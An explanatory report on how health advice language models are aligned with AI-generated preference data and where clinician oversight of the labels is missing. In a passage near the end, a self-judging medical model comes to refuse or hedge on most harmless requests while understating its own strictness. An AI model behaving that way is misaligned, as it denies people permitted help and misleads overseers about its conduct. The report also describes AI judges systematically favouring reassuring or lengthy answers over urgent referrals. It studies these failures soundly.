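# Oversight gaps when health advice models are aligned with fully synthetic preference data

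## How health advice models learn from preferences

A health advice model is a language model that answers health questions from the public or from patients, whether or not the law treats it as a medical device. Some are built for this purpose, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT also becomes one when someone asks it about a symptom. These models learn much of their manner, including how readily they tell people to see a doctor, late in training, from pairs of answers in which the better one is marked. People used to do the marking, but AI models now do much of it. AI models can also write the questions and answers, so a developer can assemble an entire training set without a clinician reading any of it.

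The Pew Research Center survey report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use AI chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. This last group gets the model's answer before any professional's, and may rely on it instead of seeing a professional.

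### Three stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and articles. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives a figure of 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1. The model learns a good deal of medicine from this text, but not how to respond to requests. Xiao and Zhu note that a model asked to summarise an article at this stage will probably continue writing the article instead.

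The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The developer collects requests together with the replies a good assistant would give, and trains the model to make those replies more probable. Tens or hundreds of thousands of examples can be enough, and sometimes fewer if their quality is high. In one of the textbook's examples, a user complains of tiredness and the chatbot asks about other symptoms. The user mentions headaches, and the chatbot asks how long they have gone on. When the user says "about a week", the chatbot suggests a healthcare professional and offers to arrange an appointment. A model that imitates enough conversations like this one learns to ask questions before giving advice.

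Imitation is limited because every example is a good answer. The model is never shown answers that are nearly right, so it learns little about what separates them from good ones. Good examples are also hard to write. Xiao and Zhu argue that people find it easier to compare answers than to produce them, and that learning from comparisons suits behaviour that is difficult to demonstrate but easy to recognise. A family doctor might struggle to write the ideal reply to an anxious message about a mole, but could probably say within a minute which of two replies the patient should receive.

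Preference training, the last stage, uses comparisons between answers. It mostly adjusts how warm the tone is, how much doubt the model expresses, and when it stops explaining and refers the person to a doctor. The physicians who review sample answers for ChatGPT look for much the same things. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), they identify answers that sound too confident, miss important context or should recommend medical care more strongly.

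It is less clear whether preference training also adds medical knowledge. *MedLLM* (2026) describes an experiment on a very small medical model, with roughly 100 million parameters, in which preference training sharply widened the margin between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers but changed accuracy little. According to the paper, the training refined distinctions the model could already draw. Results from a model this small may not apply to the models people consult, but they fit the usual view that preference training mostly selects among responses the model could already have written.

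The method also makes an assumption that only partly fits medicine. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, treats preferences as the tool for questions without a right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Much health advice involves such questions, but whether a patient needs a doctor tonight often has a right answer. A preference pair records both kinds of judgment in the same form.

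### What one label teaches

A preference pair is one question with two answers, and a label marks which answer is better. In an invented example, a parent writes, "My daughter is seven weeks old and has a temperature of 38.4 °C. She's feeding a bit less than usual but seems fine otherwise. What can I give her?"

Answer A is friendly and thorough. It says that fevers are common and usually harmless, recommends infant paracetamol by weight, light clothing and plenty of feeds, and suggests ringing the doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. Answer B is much shorter. It says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more needs a doctor the same day, however well she looks. It advises the parent to ring now, or go to an emergency department if nobody can see the baby soon, without waiting to see whether medicine lowers the fever.

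The label marks B as better. Answer A would be roughly right for a healthy four-year-old, so the whole medical difference depends on the word "weeks".

Training on this pair makes answers like B somewhat more probable and answers like A somewhat less. The label doesn't include a reason for the preference. B is more urgent than A, but it is also shorter and less warm, and it doesn't really answer the parent's question. It takes many pairs to show which of these differences led to the preference. If urgent answers are consistently preferred for young infants and rejected for adults with colds, the model can learn the distinction a clinician would want. If short answers happen to be preferred throughout, it may just learn to be brief.

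If the mark were moved from B to A, the pair would still be well formed, and no check on spelling, length or file format would catch the change. Catching it requires knowledge of fever in young infants.

### From labels to a changed model

Preference labels supplied by people are called human feedback. The older way of using them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a second model called a reward model. The reward model is usually smaller than the model being trained, and it learns from preference pairs to score any answer. The health advice model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training favours higher scores while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The labellers are no longer involved at this stage, so the reward model scores answers they never saw, using a pattern it learned from the answers they labelled.

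Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its data as records that each hold a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. DPO trains the model directly on these records, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with an earlier copy of the same model as the baseline. This is simpler than RLHF and needs less computing, which largely explains its popularity. In DPO's standard form, the dataset is fixed in advance, so a clinician with enough time could read every judgment that this stage feeds into the model.

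Labeling preference pairs takes a lot of clinicians' time. At two minutes a pair, 100,000 pairs would take one clinician more than 3,300 hours, or close to two years of full-time work. Developers outside medicine had the same problem with ordinary raters. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human data was at first assumed to be the only viable material for this kind of training, but that this assumption quickly broke down as models improved. In *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, Lambert puts the threshold at GPT-4-class models, since earlier ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough. *SpecAlign* (2026) links the spread of DPO and its variants to growing demand for preference data, which developers have met with AI-generated labels and large synthetic datasets.

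In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. This AI judge reads the question and both answers, then picks the better one. Reinforcement learning on its choices is called RLAIF, but the same labels can also be used for DPO.

Xiao and Zhu give a worked example from customer service. The judge's instructions define a good reply as one that is courteous, clear and concise and deals directly with the customer's concern. A customer asks where a late order is. One reply apologises and promises that the company is working on it, while the other dismisses the complaint with "stuff happens". The judge prefers the apology, as almost anyone would, even though it doesn't say where the order is. Because a label only ranks the two answers on offer, a polite answer can win even if it leaves out the essential information. Such an omission does little harm in customer service, but in the fever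 example the essential information is the advice to see a doctor.

A rubric is a more disciplined form of such instructions. It is a written list of criteria that a person or an AI judge uses to score an answer. For the fever question, an answer might gain points for recognising that the baby's age makes this urgent and lose points for suggesting home treatment first. Clinicians can write rubrics even when they have no time to label pairs. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that researchers measure its models using rubrics and other criteria based on the physicians' comments.

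Xiao and Zhu regard AI feedback as generally more consistent than human feedback, which is costly and inherently subjective. The publisher Manning's outline of Lambert's book describes human data as high in noise but low in bias, meaning that individual raters make mistakes that don't all lean the same way. Consistency is less useful if an AI judge keeps making the same mistake. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) points out that synthetic preferences can be no better aligned than the models that generate them and risk passing on those models' biases.

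Xiao and Zhu think AI feedback suits well-defined tasks with objective measures of success, and that human feedback has the advantage when a task depends on subtle or subjective context. Health advice includes both kinds of task. A reference book can settle the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, but not how firmly to urge a frightened person to go to the emergency department after they have said they can't afford it.

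### Degrees of synthetic data

"Synthetic" covers several quite different arrangements, and they differ most in what a clinician gets to see.

| Kind of preference set | Source of the answers | Source of the label | What clinicians have read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | People | People, who may or may not be clinicians | Every pair, if clinicians did the labelling |
| Machine answers with clinician labels | AI models | Clinicians | Every pair |
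| Machine labels with spot checks | Usually AI models | An AI judge | Only the pairs in the check |
| Fully synthetic | AI models, which also write the questions | An AI judge | No individual pair |

In ordinary RLHF, the model being trained writes the candidate answers and people only rank them, so using machine-written answers is a smaller change than it might seem. If a clinician reads both answers and picks one, every label still reflects a clinician's judgment. The two answers may share a mistake that choosing between them can't correct, but the clinician has a chance to notice it and discard the pair.

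The larger reduction in human oversight comes when an AI judge replaces people in labeling which response is better. Spot checks restore some of that oversight. If clinicians review 500 of 100,000 pairs, they can correct those labels and estimate how often the judge errs, with a precision that depends on how they drew the sample. The other 99,500 labels go into training without human review.

In fully synthetic preference data, AI models generate the question, both answers and the label. People select the models, write the instructions and perhaps commission a rubric from a panel of doctors, and published recipes for medical datasets differ a good deal on these points. These choices shape the dataset as a whole, but no person reviews individual pairs, such as two answers about a seven-week-old with a fever.

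### The oversight gap

In the rest of this report, an oversight gap exists when no qualified person has seen the individual judgments that shape a model. A qualified person is someone who can tell whether a label is medically right, so data labelled entirely by people without clinical training also has the gap. A physician who only wrote the rubric does not close it, because they have stated what a good answer should contain but have not seen how the AI judge applied the rubric to a given pair. Fully synthetic data has an oversight gap by construction. Its labels might all be right, but no qualified person can vouch for any particular one.

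An oversight gap in training is separate from a lack of testing, and a model can have either without the other. Testing evaluates the finished model's answers, and OpenAI has done a lot of it. In one comparison OpenAI describes, physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI replied to representative health conversations, and a separate panel compared their replies with the models'. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the physicians' and found that it missed fewer warning signs. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians also tested the product extensively before release. OpenAI also mentions "dedicated training" for health conversations there, but doesn't specify who or what labels the data. The tests are good evidence about the answers, but they don't show whether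 the training had an oversight gap.

Preference labels matter even when a model's answers seem good. Clinicians' hours may well do more good in testing than in labelling, since patients see only the answers, but a test can find a failure only on the kind of question it includes. OpenAI reports billions of health messages a week, so 3,500 responses are a very small sample. If no test question concerns fever in a very young baby, a model that has learned the wrong lesson about it will pass. When a test does find a failure, it shows that the model gives bad advice on that point, but somebody has to go back to the training pairs to find out whether the model learned it from a label.

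## How synthetic medical preference sets are made, and which steps no clinician sees

Anyone who reviews the training pairs later needs a record of how each one was made. Most preference sets are made and used in the same six steps. The developer gathers or generates questions, has models write competing answers, has a judge label them, filters the result, mixes it with general-purpose pairs and trains on the mixture. A clinician could check something at every step, and sometimes it is more important to check a single line of instructions than the pairs.

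### Choosing the questions

Developers usually start from existing collections of exam questions, research abstracts and exchanges from online consultation sites. For *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced 823,703 items from nine open datasets to 51,990. Software first removed near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 10, and the team kept those that scored between 5 and 9.

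The difficulty cut was meant to remove trivial and esoteric questions, and the team's medical staff audited samples of the scores. But a wrong answer to an easy question can still be dangerous. The rule about fever in very young babies is simple, so a model could plausibly rate the question about the seven-week-old as easy, and the cut would remove it. A clinician who read every remaining pair wouldn't notice that it was missing. To find out, a reviewer would need either a log of the discarded questions and their scores or a list of topics the set should cover, which a clinician could write in an afternoon.

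Even a careful write-up can leave it unclear who carried out a step. According to one passage in the ProMedical appendix, five medical professionals sorted the questions into categories, but according to another, a model sorted them using written definitions.

Other developers generate much of their material. HuatuoGPT, a Chinese medical model from 2023, was the first medical language model to use AI feedback in this way, according to its developers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, wrote seed instructions by hand and had ChatGPT expand them into 61,400 examples. Two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the doctor and one the patient, produced another 68,888 conversations from real cases. The team added 69,768 single exchanges and 25,986 longer conversations with real doctors, after language models had tidied up the doctors' often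 terse replies. They used all of this for supervised fine-tuning. In the preference stage that followed, models wrote the answers and supplied the labels, but the questions came from the real patients, so HuatuoGPT's preference pairs were not fully synthetic.

### Writing the rival answers

This step produces two or more answers to a question. The answers need to differ, or the model learns nothing from the label. HuatuoGPT's developers sampled several answers from the model they were training. The ProMedical team used three models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1) to avoid reinforcing any single model's tendencies.

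Some of ProMedical's questions came from real consultations and already had a doctor's reply. The team replaced these replies with model-written answers, arguing that scraped medical dialogues are often short and noisy and seldom include the reasoning. That criticism is fair, but as a result the set's answers contain none of the doctors' words.

A useful log for this step records which model and version wrote each answer, and from what prompt. A clinician who finds a dangerous answer can then use the log to look for others from the same source, rather than having to find them by reading on.

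### Labelling the pairs

An AI judge may also receive a reference to compare the answers with. HuatuoGPT's judge, ChatGPT, scored answers for informativeness, coherence, fit with human preferences and factual accuracy, and was given a real doctor's diagnosis for checking accuracy. This bases the label partly on a clinician's opinion without needing a clinician to read the pair. But the judge combined all four qualities into one score, so good writing could in principle offset a factual error.

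Some labels are assumed, without anyone comparing the answers. *ChiMed-GPT* (2023) describes about 4,000 questions that each came with a good answer from a doctor and a bad answer. The developers added answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and assumed a ranking: the doctor's first, then GPT-4's, then GPT-3.5's, and the bad answer last. Nobody checked whether GPT-4's answer was ever better than the doctor's.

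Google's research system AMIE, which talks with patients by text and plans their care over several visits, combines all these kinds of label. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) lists each preference dataset used for AMIE's reward model and its rater.

| What the pairs compare | Pairs | Source of the answers | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
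| Replies to a patient | 470 | AMIE against Gemini 1.5 Pro | Clinical experts |
| Cardiology management plans | 1,473 | AMIE against a human expert | The expert's plan wins by default |
| Breast cancer management plans | 100 | AMIE against a human expert | The expert's plan wins by default |
| Replies to a patient | 2,184 | AMIE or Gemini 1.5 Pro against Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Explanations of exam answers | 191 | Med-PaLM 2, an older Google medical model, against itself | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
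| Summaries of health records | 65 | Med-PaLM 2 against itself | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

The dataset has 2,043 pairs counted under human raters and 2,440 under Gemini. In 1,573 of the human pairs, the expert-written plan was preferred by default. Experts compared two answers in only 470 pairs, about a tenth of the total. The default labels still carry clinical knowledge because an expert wrote the winning plan. The team also rewrote AMIE's cardiology plans in the experts' style so that brevity alone wouldn't identify the winner.

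The split between expert and machine ratings also follows how common a disease is. The 470 expert-rated dialogues cover 464 common conditions, while the 2,184 machine-rated ones cover the same conditions and 628 uncommon ones. So no person compared replies to patients with the uncommon conditions, where a general reader is least able to spot a mistake and the judge may also be weaker. In some of these pairs, the judge model had also written one of the answers.

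Gemini scored each reply from 1 to 7. If a developer keeps only the resulting preference label, a pair scored 6 and 5 looks the same as one scored 7 and 1. Keeping the scores takes almost no extra resources and would let a clinician with limited time start with the pairs whose scores are closest.

### Filtering the results

The filter that removes examples that look faulty is usually a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro checked AMIE's simulated training dialogues for bad conduct by the doctor, good conduct, invented facts and formatting, and the team discarded any dialogue that failed one of the four checks. The team used the remaining dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, but a filter for preference pairs works the same way.

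Palepu and colleagues print the prompts, which is uncommon and very useful. The judge's list of faults includes failing to suggest urgent referral in a potentially life-threatening emergency, but the prompt says to apply this criterion "judiciously to avoid over-flagging". That may be sensible, since a filter that flagged every missing referral would teach the model to send everyone to hospital. It is still a clinical decision about how much missed danger to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. An emergency physician could review that one line of the prompt in a minute, and it affects far more examples than the physician could ever read.

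### Mixing in general preferences

Developers rarely train on medical pairs alone. The Aloe family is a set of four open medical models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and its published recipe gives the proportions. According to Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026), in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, the first round of preference training combined three kinds of data:

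- about 103,000 medical examples from a public set called UltraMedical-Preference, in which GPT-4 had ranked several answers to each question
- about 141,000 general examples, meant to steer the models away from toxic, stereotyped or otherwise harmful answers
- about 16,800 safety examples on harmful or inappropriate requests

A second round used only adversarial prompts, which are designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Most of these came from a set of 61,000. The second round therefore had no medical pairs, which had made up about 40% of the first.

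General preference sets also contain health questions. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 103,575 questions from general sets, where the labels mostly reflect the judgment of ordinary users, and found 7,034 medical ones. Physicians then relabelled the answer pairs for those questions and agreed with the original labels only 60 to 64% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. A developer who adds a general set to a medical one may be adding thousands of health labels from people with no clinical training, and a review of only the medical set would miss them all.

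The Aloe paper reports 262,000 examples in the three first-round sets, 276,000 in the whole preference pipeline, and 251,956 that entered the first round. Ordinary cleaning could explain some of the differences between these figures. Because the Barcelona team has released the data, outsiders can at least try to reconcile them, which is impossible with a private set.

### Training on the mixture

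Aloe uses standard DPO. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

−log σ( β · log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability a fixed earlier copy of the model gives the same answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Aloe sets at 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to the earlier copy. The quantity falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The Aloe team split its first-round data into five chunks and trained on each chunk once, using the model from the previous chunk as the new fixed copy.

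The formula has no term for who chose the answer or how sure they were. A label from GPT-4 counts as much as the same label from three physicians who agreed. A developer can add weights for this, but only if the log still records where each label came from.

AMIE instead used a reward model, which was trained on 4,483 pairs and then scored new replies to 13,104 dialogue prompts. A clinician could review a sample of the scored replies, but someone would have to plan that review separately from checking the labels.

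AI feedback of this kind can teach a model good clinical habits. When HuatuoGPT was tested with and without the AI feedback stage, only the version with it asked patients follow-up questions before giving an opinion. Physicians joined the project to evaluate the finished model. On single questions, they preferred it to ChatGPT in 52% of comparisons and to GPT-4 in 10.5%.

### Recipes with clinicians in them

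Clinicians are most involved in ClinAlign, a project led by the Chinese technology company Ant Group. Three physicians independently labelled each of the 7,034 pairs, and the majority decided the label. For each question, GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that fitted the physicians' choice. One physician corrected the draft and a second audited the corrections, and they repeated this until both agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

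The work took 111 reviewers 632 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 and a little over five minutes of physician time per example. If that total includes everything, those five minutes had to cover three labels and at least two readings of a rubric with 7 to 20 items. "Physician-verified" is accurate, but the verification must often have been quick.

Lyu and colleagues then looked for a way to write rubrics for new questions without physicians. They grouped recurring rubric items and, with physicians, condensed them into 119 principles, sorted by the question's urgency, the uncertainty it leaves, the user's expertise and the type of task. GPT-5.1 classified another 16,872 questions by the same criteria and wrote a rubric for each from the matching principles. No physician wrote or approved those rubrics individually. If GPT-5.1 classifies the fever question as routine, the rubric for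 that question will omit the principles for emergencies.

During training, the model writes new answers and another model, Qwen3-32B, scores them against the rubric, even for the 7,034 questions that physicians worked on. ClinAlign narrows the oversight gap a good deal by showing physicians two earlier answers to each of these questions and having them approve the criteria, but a gap remains because they did not see the scores that changed the model.

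ProMedical involves less clinician review per example. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rubrics, and medical professionals check them in batches of 500. Their corrections go into the prompt as examples for the next batch. By the end, 96.4% of rubrics passed expert review. If that rate held across the whole set, about 1,900 rubrics would still fail. GPT-4.1 then labels the answers on each criterion, and its labels matched those of human experts 93.2% of the time.

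ProMedical uses these judgments to pick the answer with fewer safety violations, whatever its other merits. If the two answers tie on safety, it compares their clinical accuracy and completeness, and only after that extras such as empathy. The friendly reply about infant paracetamol therefore loses to the blunt one if the rubric lists same-day assessment as a safety item. If Gemini left that item out, the friendly reply could win on completeness, so a clinician has good reason to check the safety items first.

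Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google (2026) built RubricsTree, a tree of more than 100 reusable yes-or-no checks. An expert panel led by an experienced physician wrote the checks after going through 4,000 real user queries. For each new question, a model selects the branches that seem relevant, and a judge answers the checks on them. The researchers used RubricsTree mainly for evaluation, but they also trained three small Qwen models with its scores as a reward, which improved the models' results on a health test by 40 to 67%.

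No clinician sees which checks the model selects for a given question, and the researchers acknowledge that it may sometimes skip rare but safety-critical ones. Clinicians don't set the weights either. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it, so a check in a group of ten counts half as much as one in a group of five at the same level. This avoids arguments about weighting, but the importance of emergency advice then depends partly on how the panel happened to arrange the tree.

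In the last arrangement, AI feedback comes before physician feedback. *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained this way to write up clinic visits. The model is a tool for doctors, not a health advice model, but the same order of training would work for either. Licensed internists first agreed on a standard format for the notes. The team then trained the model with AI feedback on roughly 680 mostly synthetic dialogues, using Gemini 1.0 Pro as the teacher. Finally, the team ran two rounds of DPO on physicians' preferences between the model's own notes for 147 dialogues.

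The three physicians reported that the most common problems in the first batch of notes were inaccurate or invented information. The team said the AI feedback stage had already reduced invented information, but the physicians still found plenty. After one round of training on the physicians' preferences, two of the three saw a marked improvement. The result is small and informal, but it suggests that a little clinical labelling at the end can catch errors that a larger amount of machine feedback misses.

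### The case for leaving clinicians out

Developers have good reasons to use synthetic labels, and they most often cite cost. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) says the expense of trained human annotators limits human preference data. It traces AI feedback to a general assistant that learned harmlessness from machine labels and helpfulness from human ones. Based on ClinAlign's accounts, human preference data for 100,000 medical examples would cost about $216,000 at the $24 an hour ClinAlign paid, or about $1.3 million at $150 an hour. That cost rules it out for most university groups and many hospitals, but it is much harder to accept as an obstacle for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

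More money doesn't increase the supply of clinicians, and larger training sets are useful in themselves. Lyu and colleagues held computing effort fixed and varied the number of different training questions from 1,000 to 20,000. Scores on the hard part of HealthBench, a public test that uses physicians' rubrics, rose with every increase, most steeply up to 5,000. Synthetic sets can also cover conditions that a small panel of clinicians won't, such as AMIE's 628 uncommon conditions.

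Clinicians are also inconsistent. The three physicians in ClinAlign agreed unanimously on only 55.2% of pairs, and their overall kappa was 0.47, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A developer may reasonably doubt a single doctor's label. An AI judge with fixed instructions will usually be more consistent, but a two-to-one split among physicians can show that a question may be one on which competent doctors differ, and a single machine label doesn't record this.

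Privacy is another common reason for using synthetic data. Wang and colleagues note that many healthcare providers are reluctant to send patient data to outside AI services, and their 1,291 synthetic dialogues could be published without exposing anyone. Privacy is a strong argument for synthetic questions and answers but not for synthetic labels, because a clinician can label an invented patient's question without seeing anyone's records.

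The best argument for synthetic preference data may be that AI feedback works. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels. But models trained with AI feedback did about as well as those trained with human feedback on two tasks, and better on a third. These were general tasks such as summarisation, where a slightly wrong preference seldom hurts anyone.

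ClinAlign compares medical rubrics written by GPT-5.1 with versions corrected by physicians. A small model that scored 5.2% on the hard HealthBench questions rose to 21.2% after training with the unedited rubrics and to 22.9% with the corrected ones. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the unedited rubrics did better, at 85.3% against 81.7%. Physicians' editing seems to have helped rather little here. But GPT-5.1 wrote even the unedited rubrics with the physicians' preferred answer in view, so the experiment shows what happens when clinicians label pairs but skip the editing, not when they do neither.

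### What developers disclose

AMIE's table is the most detailed account here of health preference data from a frontier developer, but it describes a research system built on Gemini 1.5, which Google has long since replaced. The RubricsTree paper is newer, but its reward experiments used small open models, so they don't show how Google trains its own products. The paper also reports its internal studies only in aggregate, to protect proprietary clinical content. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's health training doesn't specify who or what labels the data. Most of the published full recipes come from researchers using small models and public datasets, and the table below compares theirs with Google's.

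| Recipe | Questions | Answers | Labels or scores | What clinicians reviewed before or during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT | Real patients | The model in training | ChatGPT, with a doctor's diagnosis for reference | No pairs |
| Aloe, medical part | A public medical set | AI models | GPT-4 | No pairs, as far as the recipe describes |
| AMIE | Mostly simulated patients, plus specialist cases | AI models and human experts | Experts or default for 2,043 pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 2,440 | 470 direct comparisons; experts also wrote 1,573 winning plans |
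| ClinAlign | Real users | AI models | Three physicians per pair, then Qwen3-32B during training | All 7,034 original pairs and rubrics, but not the rubrics for 16,872 added questions |
| ProMedical | Nine public sets, cut down mainly by software | Three AI models | GPT-4.1, using rubrics by Gemini 3 Pro | Batches of 500 rubrics, and samples of other steps |
| RubricsTree as a reward | A public health test | Small Qwen models | An AI judge, using checks that a model selects | The list of checks and 4,000 user queries |
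| Clinical notes | Synthetic and scripted clinic dialogues | The model in training and Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini as teacher, then physicians | The note format, and the model's notes for 147 dialogues |

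## What AI judges get wrong in medical answers

Most of these recipes have an AI judge make the final choice between two answers. The high agreement between ProMedical's judge and human experts is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree with each other. If two physicians disagree on a quarter of the answers, a judge can agree with at most one of them on each of those, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 87.5%.

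### How often clinicians agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large public record of physicians judging health answers. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A single model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against these criteria.

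To check this grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same met-or-not-met decisions on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians applied one criterion to the same answer, and their verdicts differed in 22.5% of cases. Much of the agreement in the other 77.5% could be due to chance, because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree in about 65% of cases.

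The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient doctors don't explain the disagreement. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% of those in which the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same rate as when nothing was uncertain. Developers could avoid some disagreement by writing fuller questions, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

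Pathologists have the same difficulty with borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies overall but on only 48% of those with atypia, a borderline finding. When the same pathologist read an atypia slide twice, the two readings matched 53% of the time. A single clinician's label is therefore a weak reference standard (the judgment treated as correct) for borderline pairs, so ClinAlign had good reason to collect three labels.

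### How often AI judges agree with clinicians

GPT-4.1 agreed with the HealthBench physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. OpenAI measured this with macro F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the results. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and physicians compared with other physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

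MedHELM, another set of medical tests, gave a similar result. Its panel of AI judges had a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Borgohain and Mariathas think the panel's small lead probably reflects consistency more than better judgment.

When physicians have written the criteria, replacing one physician judge with GPT-4.1 probably reduces accuracy only slightly on average. The physicians disagree with each other too much for the comparison to detect smaller differences. A judge somewhat better than most doctors and one somewhat worse could both score about 0.7.

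A Chinese evaluator of medical ethics has far higher accuracy figures. Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers labelled by six experts in medicine and bioethics. The model makes six yes-or-no judgments about an answer, such as whether the answer encourages something unsafe and whether it cites the relevant rules. Its accuracy on these judgments ranged from 97.0% to 100%.

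The task is narrow, with 12 scenarios and rules drawn from 260 Chinese legal, ethical and clinical documents. Accuracy can also look misleadingly high when risky answers are rare. The team found a risk in only 3.4% of answers from the largest DeepSeek reasoning model, so a judge that never reported a risk would be right about 97% of the time on those answers. The result still shows that a judge can do well in a limited field after training on examples labelled by experts. It is weaker evidence that a general model without such training, the kind most synthetic recipes use, would do well.

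Some developers let a model judge its own answers. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) had four small models classify their own replies to harmless and harmful medical requests as accepting, cautious or refusing. They compared these classifications with GPT-4o-mini's, which had matched the researchers' own labels well on 200 answers. Those of Llama-3B, the smallest model, stayed close to GPT-4o-mini's throughout training, but those of Meditron-8B, which has extra medical training, did not. After one round of training on its own judgments, Meditron-8B refused or hedged on 79% of harmless requests, up from 17%, and its self-evaluation understated how strict it was becoming.

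Self-evaluation was adequate for only one model, and only for judging whether to refuse. The models that agreed poorly with GPT-4o-mini before training were the ones whose self-evaluation later gave misleading results, so a developer can check that agreement before generating any labels.

### Random and systematic errors

An agreement rate doesn't show where the wrong labels are. Random errors are equally likely on any pair, while systematic errors cluster in one kind of question or answer and are wrong in the same way. Suppose 500 of 100,000 pairs concern fever in young babies, and the judge labels 95% of all pairs correctly. If its errors are random, about 25 of those 500 labels are wrong. If it always picks the friendly, reassuring reply, all 500 could be wrong with its overall accuracy still at 95%.

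Extra labellers reduce random error. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. Rerunning the same AI judge, however many times, reduces only the part of its error that changes from run to run. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) put that part at 7.3% of verdicts in *JHealthBench-L*, a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan.

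Disagreements among physicians look mostly random because they depend little on which physician is judging, although they are more common where information is missing. The AI judges' errors described below are more likely to be systematic, so a model trained on their preferences can learn them, whereas random errors tend to average out in training.

### Length, polish and familiar style

A long answer has more chances to earn points. HealthBench adds points for each criterion an answer meets and deducts them only for faults that a physician thought to list, so an extra paragraph often doesn't lower the score. A model asked about a cold might list eight possible causes and six remedies. A shorter reply that recommends rest and names two signs that should prompt a call to the doctor may be more useful to someone who feels ill, but it could meet fewer criteria.

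HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, tests replies to clinicians' questions in 525 conversations. It adjusts its scores for answer length. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses the test and notes that length can influence automated evaluation. The adjustment applies to test scores, so it doesn't estimate how many training labels were decided by length alone. A developer could get a rough idea by counting how often the longer answer is preferred in the training data and having clinicians read some of those pairs.

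AI judges can also rate polished advice above a good question. In *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 4,000 pairs of replies from online consultations, each with one reply from a real doctor and one from ChatGPT. GPT-4 labeled one reply in each pair as better, and the team trained a model on these labels with DPO. They then tested the model on 72 simulated patients, who revealed symptoms only when asked.

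The share of important symptoms the model uncovered fell from 10.8% to 6.6%, while the share of appropriate medical tests it recommended rose from 26.3% to 42.2%. A short question like "How long have you had the pain?" can seem inadequate next to a full paragraph of advice, even when it is the right next step. GPT-4 did better when given rules based on a flowchart of how doctors conduct a consultation. Training on the labels it produced with those rules raised the share of important symptoms uncovered to 24.1% and the share of correct diagnoses from 39.1% to 56.7%.

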